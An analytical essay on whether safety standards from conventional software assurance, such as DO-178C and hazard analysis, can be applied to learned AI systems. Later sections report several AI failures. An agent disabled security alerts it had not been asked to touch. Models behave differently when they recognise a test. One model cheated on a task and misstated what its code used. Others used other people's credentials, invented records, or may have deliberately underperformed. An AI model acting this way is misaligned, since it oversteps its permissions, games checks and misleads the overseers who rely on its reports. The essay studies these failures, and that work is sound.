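# Can safety standards say what a responsible AI developer must do? A comparison with conventional software assurance

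## How conventional software is assured, and what that leaves uncertain

Software assurance means giving good, documented reasons to believe that a software system will not cause certain harms. It developed around machines whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, trains and medical devices. Companies that write software for these machines work to safety standards, which are published documents that set out what a developer must do, and what records it must keep, before a regulator will let the product into service. Civil aviation is the usual model. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* calls aviation's safety record exemplary and attributes it to years of accumulated practice in analysis, design and development.

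People who want AI developers to act responsibly, or to take reasonable care, often hope for a standard like those for conventional software, which an auditor or a court could check. But today's AI systems get their behaviour mainly from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. Whether the older methods would work for AI depends on what they involve and why people trust them. The reasons for that trust are less settled than aviation's safety record might suggest.

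### The world and the machine

A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must or must not do in the world. For an autopilot that holds altitude, a requirement might be that the aircraft stays within 100 feet of the altitude the pilot selected. A *specification* is a description of how the system is to behave, precise enough that somebody can check the built system against it. The autopilot's specification might include a rule that when the measured altitude falls below the selected one by a given amount, the program moves the elevator by a given amount.

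An autopilot can follow its specification exactly while the aircraft drifts off its altitude, because a blocked pressure port is giving it a false reading. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) explains this problem using the computer scientist Michael Jackson's distinction between requirements, which belong to the language of the world, and specifications, which belong to the language of the machine. She argues that it is particularly hard to show that a specification faithfully captures the requirements, because doing so means understanding both, and because people are bad at fully describing what they need.

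Engineers do two kinds of checking. *Verification* checks that the built system meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the requirements and the specification are the right ones for the system's purpose and hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. Validation cannot be, because it depends on someone having thought of the right dangers. Engineers search for these dangers through *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the circumstances in which a system could lead to harm. It takes skill and experience, and even the best methods miss some hazards.

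### Eight steps from the environment to the case for safety

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for more than 35 years, reduce the traditional assurance process to eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI safety. They use an autopilot as one of their examples.

1. The engineers describe the environment. They gather what they know about the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the people and other systems on board, and the sensors, including how and how often each sensor fails. The product is a model of the world in which the autopilot will have to work. Trained pilots are part of that model, and the untrained public is not.

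2. From this model and the purpose of the product they write the system requirements. These describe effects on the environment (the aircraft keeps its altitude within a set range) and leave open how the software will bring them about.

3. Hazard analysis takes the environment and the requirements together and yields a list of hazards. One hazard for the autopilot is a nose-down movement that nobody commanded. In a common method called HAZOP, analysts go through the outputs of the system with a list of guidewords and ask what might happen if this output came late, or wrong, or not at all.

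4. The hazards lead to safety requirements, which constrain the system requirements and fix acceptable failure rates. In civil aviation a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole service life of all aircraft of a type. In addition, no single fault may bring one about.

5. Requirements validation takes the hazards and the safety requirements and asks whether the requirements, if the system met them, would eliminate or mitigate every hazard. The answer often sends the engineers back. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they must now consider what happens when the suppression system fails. They go round until the list stops changing.

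6. The system specification turns the validated requirements into a description of how the system is to work. Engineers who notice a danger while they write it, or later while they code, pass the danger back up, and validation reopens.

7. Programmers implement the specification, and verifiers establish that specification and code satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this before the system runs, by review, analysis and testing. They can also do it while the system runs, by means of a *guard*, a simpler and separately assured component that checks the system and blocks unsafe actions. The more critical the system, the more independent of the developers the verifiers must be.

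8. An assurance case (a safety case, in the older term) joins the results of all this into one argument that the system is safe, and an authority uses the argument to decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, which they take from a proposed basis for future aircraft certification in the United States. The first is to show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The second is to show that the code is correct and complete with respect to the specification. The third is to show that any code that no requirement called for does no unacceptable harm. A software library is the standard example of such code. An autopilot may need only three trigonometric functions, but the programmers install the whole library.

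### DO-178C, a standard at work

Each industry has standards that codify parts of these steps in detail. The standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. According to Holloway's *Explicate ‘78* (2015), it was published in December 2011 and recognized by regulators in 2013. Compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for about two decades. Under *AC 20 115D*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, DO-178C is one acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A developer who uses it should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level.

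Before anyone applies DO-178C, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft system assigns the software one of five levels, based on how bad the consequences would be if it failed. Rapita Systems, a company that serves avionics developers, gives the number of objectives for each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
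| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The number of objectives barely changes between levels A and B and falls by more than half between C and D. The count understates the difference between A and B, because level A requires more of the objectives to be checked by people independent of the developers. An objective is a result the developer must reach in planning, design, coding or verification. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which covers the previous edition, explains that each objective has activities for reaching it and records that serve as evidence.

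Much of the evidence consists of *traceability*. Goodloe explains that at every stage of refinement, engineers have to demonstrate the connection back to the original requirements and safety analyses. For the autopilot, a reviewer should be able to trace a line of code to a design decision, then to a requirement about altitude, and perhaps to the hazard of an uncommanded pitch-down. The reviewer should also be able to start from any requirement and find its code and tests. If a link is missing, the engineers may have left out a required function or added one that nobody asked for.

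At level A the developer must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding form of *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the program moves the elevator only if altitude hold is on, the sensor reading is valid and the pilot is not pushing the stick. The whole expression is a decision, and each of its three parts is a condition. The tests must use every entry and exit point in the code and make every decision and every condition both true and false. They must also show that changing any one condition alone can change the decision. Four well-chosen tests are enough for the three conditions here, whereas an exhaustive check would need eight.

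Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run. If the requirements omit the case where two altitude sensors disagree, and the programmers therefore never write a branch for it, the tests can reach full coverage without anyone noticing the gap.

DO-178C is mostly a *process standard*, meaning it prescribes how a company develops a product, not what the product must achieve. An auditor can confirm that a developer met all 71 objectives, but this does not establish a failure rate, which is what the safety requirements originally called for.

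### How much a test can show

After a software disaster, the press and the public usually complain that the developers did not test enough. A regulator might therefore drop the objectives and ask for a long enough test instead, but that test would have to be impractically long.

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run would be a surprise if p were large, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

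(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

After a thousand trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the software's failure rate is below about 3 in a thousand. If one of those trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 in a thousand.

The fleet of a modern airliner type makes about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over its whole life, averaging about 90 minutes each. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that for no catastrophic failure to occur in that time, the failure rate must be no higher than about one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If each hour counts as a trial, showing this rate by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

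Other ways of posing the problem give different figures, but none is useful to a manufacturer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. Even odds is a much weaker standard than 95% confidence, but reaching it for the next billion hours still takes a billion hours of testing without failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the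 expected wait is about 10¹⁰ hours. That is over a million years on one machine, or 114 years on ten thousand machines.

Repairing the program each time it fails and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much either. Butler and Finelli applied a model of this kind to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing the first six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. But the model predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to find. Progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure,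 the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

All these figures are optimistic because they assume that the test inputs resemble those of real use and that the tester can always tell a right output from a wrong one. Cheaper computing has made test duration less of a problem since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers can now run very long tests on emulators. It is then uncertain whether the emulator is accurate and whether the outputs are judged correctly.

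### Process as a stand-in for proof

The people who wrote the avionics standard knew about this problem. They had looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification so that they could set numerical limits on it, but they set none because they concluded that no available method deserved the necessary confidence. Littlewood and Strigini unkindly described this position as demanding a very low failure probability that nobody can demonstrate, so that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C to show that it also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, again because of a lack of confidence in the results.

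The standard prescribes a way of working, in the expectation that software made this way will contain few or no faults. A good process is thus a proxy for a failure rate that nobody can measure in advance.

A good development process proves very little about whether a product is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a method has produced n products, all reliable enough, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, which is far above one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and nobody has a way to measure that resemblance for software. Combining a good process with a long failure-free test helps, but by their calculations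 not dramatically.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about the combination. Suppose that examining a system's design and the way it was built has made an assessor 95% confident that it contains no faults. Then n hours without failure justify expecting about another 10n, whereas an observer who knew only the operating record could expect only n. The manufacturer also does not need assurance for the whole life of the fleet on the first day. Few aircraft fly in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total, and 10,000 hours of testing would cover that. The first year's flying then counts as evidence for the second. Philip Koopman objects to this stepwise procedure where it rests on tests and accumulating experience alone, but accepts it where there is justified confidence to begin with. He also points out that the early passengers bear more risk than the later ones. Bloomfield and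 Rushby concede this but reply that the risk is tolerable at every stage.

The argument then depends on the 95% figure. That figure comes from the process, so the question of what a good process proves remains open. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the prescribed practices improve the chances of success. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, could not agree on what using the practices recommended for a given level implies about a system's dependability. Some supporters of the avionics standard had meanwhile used the 1993 argument in its defence. They said that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, certifying aircraft without such a demonstration was right. That is a fair reason not to require the demonstration, but it does not show that the prescribed process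 achieves that failure rate.

### Where aircraft software has failed

The better argument for the process is aviation's safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The verification methods are elementary, mostly code review, automated analysis of the program text, and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them. The failures have been in requirements validation, often together with the description of the environment, the requirements and the hazard analysis that feed into it.

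This is a summary from two people with long experience, not a count, and it depends partly on how one classifies the cases. Whenever software misbehaves because nobody specified the correct behavior, the fault counts as a requirements fault. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows why this classification is not arbitrary.

The Boeing 737 MAX carried flight-control software known as MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep. It led to two fatal crashes, and the US regulator grounded the fleet from 2019 to 2020. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the case as typical, though egregious. Nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor, so the software responded to a false reading as its designers meant it to respond to a true one. Checking the code against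 its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification had the same omission. More tests of the same kind, or higher test coverage, would not have helped either.

An oversight of this sort also weakens later checks. The safety assessment sets the software level, so if analysts underrate a hazard, the developer has fewer objectives to meet. An auditor checking the file against those objectives would find it complete.

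### What holds conventional assurance up

If the statistics cannot confirm the required failure rate, and the process cannot guarantee good requirements, people's confidence in aircraft software has to come from agreed requirements, an understanding of how the implementation works, and a track record that links practice to outcome.

Pilots, manufacturers and regulators broadly agree on what it means to hold altitude, and they can write it down. Goodloe calls a specification *actionable* if it is precise enough to distinguish right behaviour from wrong. The simplest form requires that if a condition ψ is true when the system starts, the system will finish in a state where a condition φ is true. Tests, proofs and guards all need some φ to check against. The 737 MAX shows that people can agree on a requirement that is still incomplete.

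The second support, understanding, comes partly from restricting how software is written. Developers of flight software commonly ban some everyday programming techniques, such as claiming memory while the program runs or letting a function call itself, because these make it harder to predict how much memory and time the program will need. The bans limit design choices but produce a program that people can analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that failure rates below one in a billion demand near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with each. Without that understanding, there would be no basis for the 95% confidence that makes a feasible amount of testing useful.

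The track record depends on institutions as much as on engineering. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators examine them dispassionately, and the regulator orders corrections for the whole fleet. A statistical model by Peter Bishop, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, indicates that under plausible assumptions, finding and fixing faults this way makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The record is evidence for the whole set of practices, applied by experienced firms to systems that change slowly. It doesn't show how much any one practice contributes, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to prescribe a single practice from aviation elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody even collects figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

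Most commercial software is built entirely outside this regime, and there is no agreed legal duty of care to take its place. Shaw describes its developers as working until the result is good enough for the task, which is often sensible because many failures cost less to tolerate than to prevent. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council committee proposed that developers should at least state explicitly which properties they claim for a system and under which conditions. The committee expected this to work better than the approaches then in wide use.

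The practice of accepting software that is good enough can fail on a very large scale. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals, banks and airlines, at an estimated cost of more than five billion dollars. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its last code release in February, that the code had been fine for months, and that it had sent out only data that night.

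## Why a learned system has no specification that can be checked

CrowdStrike's explanation relied on a distinction between code, which the company had validated, and data, which it had not. That distinction gives no protection in a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. The data take the place of a specification, but nobody can read them to find out what the system should do.

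### A pedestrian detector

One part of a driverless car locates pedestrians in each camera image. The requirement that the car must not hit people is easy to state. To build the detector in the conventional way, an engineer would also need a specification, which here would be a rule for deciding from the brightness of each pixel whether the image shows a pedestrian.

Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies pedestrians from the pixels of an image. Defining a pedestrian as an upright shape with a head, two arms and two legs would exclude a person in a wheelchair, a woman bending down to tie her shoe and a man whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, and it would include a shop-window mannequin. Each correction creates new exceptions. Even a perfect description in these terms would be of little use to a programmer, because "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

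So the developers collect many images and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. Training then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network, written θ, to make the average error on the marked images as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ error(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N images, yᵢ is the human label for it, and f is the network's output. The labels define the desired output only for these N images. Two detectors can give the same output on all of them and still give different outputs on a new image, such as one of a man carrying a mattress.

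The people who label the images usually work from a written guide that tells them whether to mark a cyclist who is walking beside her bicycle, or a reflection in a window. The guide works because its readers already know what a person looks like. Shaw argues that much of the knowledge on which a system's fitness depends is tacit in this way, and that a learned system gets only the "digital shadow" of this knowledge, the traces it left in the recorded data. If the images come from a city where few people use wheelchairs outdoors, the system will have few examples of wheelchair users to learn from.

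Bloomfield and Rushby say the general difficulty with AI lies in two of their eight steps, specifying the system and verifying that the built system meets the specification. Both steps rely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is rarely possible for learned behaviour.

### Tracing, coverage and the oracle problem

An aviation reviewer can trace a line of code back to a requirement, and a requirement forward to its code. The code of a learned pedestrian detector is a short, general routine that multiplies and adds numbers, and with different parameters it could detect tumours in X-rays. The detector's behaviour comes from its millions of parameters, and no single parameter can be traced to a requirement such as detecting people in wheelchairs.

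An engineer can still link that requirement to images of wheelchair users in the training set and to test results on further images. These links are useful because they show that somebody thought of wheelchair users, but they don't identify which part of the network implements the requirement. The reverse check, for functions that nobody asked for, works even less well. If most people in the training images were on zebra crossings and the network came to rely on the stripes, no broken link in the records would reveal this.

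Structural coverage, by contrast, becomes far too easy to achieve. In ordinary code, a programmer writes branches to distinguish between cases, so a branch that no test has entered is a case that no test has tried. The detector's routine has hardly any branches, and a single image may run every line of it. One could instead count each artificial neuron as a branch, since in a common design a neuron passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. But a network of 10,000 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, too many for any test suite to cover. Under a weaker measure, each neuron need only be active in at least one test. Tests can meet that requirement without including any images of wheelchairs, because the neurons do not correspond to cases that anyone distinguished.

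Software testers also need a way to decide whether an output is right, which they call an *oracle*. The lack of a reliable one is the *oracle problem*. For an autopilot that holds altitude, the oracle subtracts the actual altitude from the target altitude. For the detector, the oracle is a person who looks at the image and follows the same guide as the people who labelled the training data. If that guide omits people lying in the road, the test labels will omit them too.

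An average detection rate can hide such gaps. If one in a thousand pedestrians in the test images uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else still finds 99.9% of pedestrians. A developer can test detection of wheelchair users separately, and by the 3/n rule, about 3,000 images of them without a miss would support a miss rate below one in a thousand. But somebody must first think of testing for wheelchair users, and then for wheelchair users at night. Identifying these cases again requires hazard analysis, which extra computing power does not replace.

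### What a proof about a neural network establishes

Mathematical proof might seem to offer a way around all this, and *formal verification* of neural networks is an active field. Its most familiar theorems are about stability under small changes. Let f(x) be the detector's score for an image x, and suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. For a particular image x₀ that does show a pedestrian, a verifier tries to prove that

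f(x) > 0 for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

In words, no change of at most ε per pixel can make the system miss the pedestrian. If each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can stay as it is or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with almost 4,800 digits. A single proof covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do.

The simplest method of proof calculates the range of values that each step of the network can produce. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and a tiny network computes h = max(0, a − b) and then the score 2h − 0.3. The verifier must prove that the score stays positive when each brightness changes by up to 0.1. In that case a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so h lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the score between 0.1 and 0.9, which proves the claim.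 If the brightnesses may change by up to 0.2, both can reach 0.4, the score drops to −0.3, and the claim is false. In a large network the calculated ranges grow wider from layer to layer, so this method often fails to prove true claims. More exact methods take much more computing.

No safety requirement is stated in terms of ε. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than any ε a verifier can handle. The theorem also assumes that x₀ is labelled correctly, so it can hold for a detector that misses a wheelchair user in x₀ and in every image within ε of it. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would keep a car from ever moving, yet it passes the stability test for every pedestrian.

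Proofs about neural networks can be relevant to safety. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The inputs were quantities such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, so a safety condition could be written in terms of them and proved over a stated range of values. For instance, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These networks were learned systems too, but people could state the danger in terms of their inputs, which they cannot do for the pedestrian detector. The networks were also tiny by present standards, with a few hundred neurons each, and the computation needed for exact proof rises steeply with size.

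### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would supply the missing language. It calls for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, built from three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme along these lines.

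For the driverless car, the specification might put an upper limit on the probability of hitting a person. This is much better than a theorem about pixels, because it concerns what happens on the street. But the world model is now the difficult part, because it has to describe how people behave near roads and how light from them reaches the camera. If its builders leave out people in wheelchairs, the proof can still be valid, but it won't apply to streets where people use them.

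Bloomfield and Rushby find only weak forms of assurance in most AI safety plans, but they regard this proposal as an exception. They object that it covers only three of the eight traditional steps: the description of the environment, the safety requirements, and verification. It does not separately provide for hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall case for safety, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. They allow that the missing steps may be implicit. Whoever builds the world model will probably have to search for hazards to do so, but the 737 MAX was unsafe even though its engineers had to think about sensors to build it. Hazard analysis is a separate step because people who are busy building something are poor at noticing what they have left out.

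### Models without a fixed task

Unlike the pedestrian detector, a *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, has no single fixed task or setting. Customers use it for legal drafts, programming, medical questions and companionship. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this makes the first five of the eight steps hard as well, from describing the environment to validating the requirements.

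The guideword method is hard to apply to a language model. The analyst takes an output and asks what happens if it is wrong. If the output is the dose of a medicine, the answer depends on whether the reader is a novelist, a pharmacist who will check it, or a parent with a sick child. The model's developer doesn't know who the reader is, or whether the surrounding product checks doses before displaying them. Harm depends on the environment in which the model is used, and there are too many environments to analyse, most of which don't exist yet.

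Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The 737 MAX shows the risk of reusing evidence from a different setting. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, report that Boeing pointed regulators to the flight-control subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. General-purpose models are constantly moved between settings in this way, because they are sold as usable in many of them.

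One response is to imagine the worst cases and work backwards. Bloomfield and Rushby see this approach in the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which concentrate on malicious users and catastrophic outcomes. They complain that nobody explained how these cases were chosen, and that other well-known studies, which looked at uses such as healthcare and law, found quite different hazards. A worst-case list can be a sensible place to begin, but it does not come from a systematic search, and an auditor cannot tell what is missing from it.

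The alternative is to leave hazard analysis to the companies that build particular products on the model. They know the users and the task but not the model, so they need its developer to make some general claims that they can rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby ask which claims would be most useful to these companies.

### Behaviour documents as specifications

The most obvious candidates for a specification are in two published documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls a constitution for its model Claude. Both describe in ordinary English how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic's relies mainly on principles and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post about testing whether models behave as intended, includes violations of Model Spec principles among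 the failures that the company's tests look for.

Critics can hold the companies to these documents, which contain rules clear enough to check in most cases. But in situations the companies did not foresee, much depends on how the model interprets the words. OpenAI describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

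Conventional engineers have made the same kind of mistake. Shaw retells an example from Nancy Leveson about a computer-controlled chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The systems engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the settings in the program, including the position of a valve that had just opened to let in more catalyst. A fault occurred, the valve stayed where it was, and the reactor overheated.

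The programmers' reading of "controlled variables", however, was fixed in the code before the reactor ran, and a reviewer who knew about reactors could have found it there. The agent formed its reading of "messages" while it worked, and a slightly different request might have produced another. A behaviour document is closer to a requirement than to a specification. The model supplies the missing specification afresh each time, and nobody reviews that specification before the model acts on it.

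In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested how well 16 models from six developers complied with their developers' own documents. They broke the documents into more than a hundred separate statements about behaviour, generated prompts aimed at each one, and had AI models judge the answers. They deliberately set a modest standard, which was that a company's models should satisfy its own document in the opinion of its own models. They still found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

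*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the documents by giving twelve leading models generated situations in which two legitimate principles conflict, so that no answer can fully satisfy both. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 situations. Divergence between two companies' models is weak evidence of a flaw in either document, since each company trains its models to its own, but the researchers traced many of the cases to principles that contradicted one another or allowed several readings. AI judges deciding whether answers complied with OpenAI's document agreed with one another only moderately.

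Later testers have gone further in splitting these texts into checkable pieces. For one set of tests from 2026, testers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 tenets and used an AI auditor to press Claude on each of them, in conversations of up to 30 turns. This is useful and resembles how a test team goes through a list of requirements. But it cannot remove the oracle problem, because whether an answer was "honest" or "respectful of the user's autonomy" is a judgement. If competent judges disagree, the compliance rate depends partly on which judge was chosen.

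### Why more testing does not fill the gap

Testers who cannot check a system against a specification might instead run it for a long time, count the failures and rely on the record. The 3/n rule justifies relying on that record only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, the system stays the same, and the testers recognise failures. General-purpose models make each of these conditions harder to meet.

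Even if all of these assumptions held, a million test conversations without a harmful answer would support a harmful-answer rate below 3 in a million. A service with 100 million conversations could still give up to 300 harmful answers a day.

Real use is also hard to imitate in tests. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a research post from November, Anthropic points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Many of those tests consist of single prompts, whereas people who want harmful information often approach it gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

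Business Standard describes one of the post's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to the answers, and that the tested model fail if any of its replies in the conversation is inappropriate. Under this rule, a model that answers properly 99% of the time would pass a twenty-reply conversation only 82% of the time if its errors were independent, and they are not independent when the user is trying to cause one.

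The choice of what to count matters just as much. Many tests count refusals, so a model that refuses every question about suicide scores very well while giving no help to the people who most need an answer. Anthropic wants developers to measure harmful compliance and needless refusal together, and to check AI judges against human experts, because AI judges can favour long answers or pass a dangerous answer that carries a warning. These recommendations are sensible and make tests better measurements, but they do not make a collection of tests a sample of everything that users will do.

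The system also changes with each retraining. Its parameters are new, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials should start again, as it would after a repair to an ordinary program. An engineer who changes one function of an ordinary program can often show that the others are unaffected, but nobody can show this for a retrained network. The version tested may also differ from the version released. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about its Mythos 5.2 model, the outside evaluator METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

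A further difficulty, which would not arise with a pedestrian detector, is that some models identify a situation as a test in their written reasoning, and their behaviour can change as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

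The explanation seems to be what the model thinks is being tested. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it assumed the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The real cases were only roughly comparable to the test cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

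Other evidence suggests the opposite. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also illustrates the oracle problem, because some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked so honest that the author suspected the automatic grader of wrongly marking them as cheating. Closer inspection showed that the model had misstated which numbers its code used.

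Test results cannot be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount, because the OpenAI models looked worse in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 looked better once the prompt mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company is also concerned that a model might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that present evidence does not strongly support the claim that such assessments are reliable.

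OpenAI accepts in its post that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and it combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. The fixed tests are still of some use for comparing models, since models that scored better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. The auditors are good at finding failures, and they caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. But a search that adapts to what it finds is not a random sample, so finding nothing doesn't let us estimate a failure rate. To put a bound like 3/n on that rate, we would need to know how likely the auditor is to find the faults that exist.

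### A measurement that depends on a definition

A test result can also depend on a definition that the test's users never see. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model cheats in some of its runs, the estimate might be 10 hours if those runs count as failures and 240 hours if they count as successes.

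The second of these invented figures is 24 times the first, even though the model is the same. Counting a cheated run as a success has to give a higher estimate than counting it as a failure. A company that wants to know how much work it can hand over to the model should count cheating as failure, because it doesn't want work done that way. But someone who worries about what the model could accomplish by illegitimate means may have good reason to count it as a success.

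Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of AI safety tests ask what the test measured and which claims the result supports. If the answers can range from 10 to 240 hours, a law or standard could not just set a threshold of, say, 50 hours. It would also have to define success, because the definition would decide whether the model was above or below the threshold. Drafters can fix this part of the difficulty by choosing and publishing a scoring rule, but they cannot supply the pedestrian detector's missing specification that way.

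### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

Shaw argues that conventional software specifications are incomplete in practice and change as people learn more. They treat some properties rigorously and others hardly at all. Someone who has worked on ordinary software may therefore feel that AI's critics are unfair to compare it with an ideal of complete, precise specifications that conventional software never met.

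Kroll and colleagues dispute the idea that AI is so alien that it needs entirely new safety methods. Long before learned systems, engineers often assumed a narrower range of behavior than their systems were capable of. Accidents can also happen when every component follows its specification. Kroll and colleagues see safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and incentives, and argue that AI systems viewed this way are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment".

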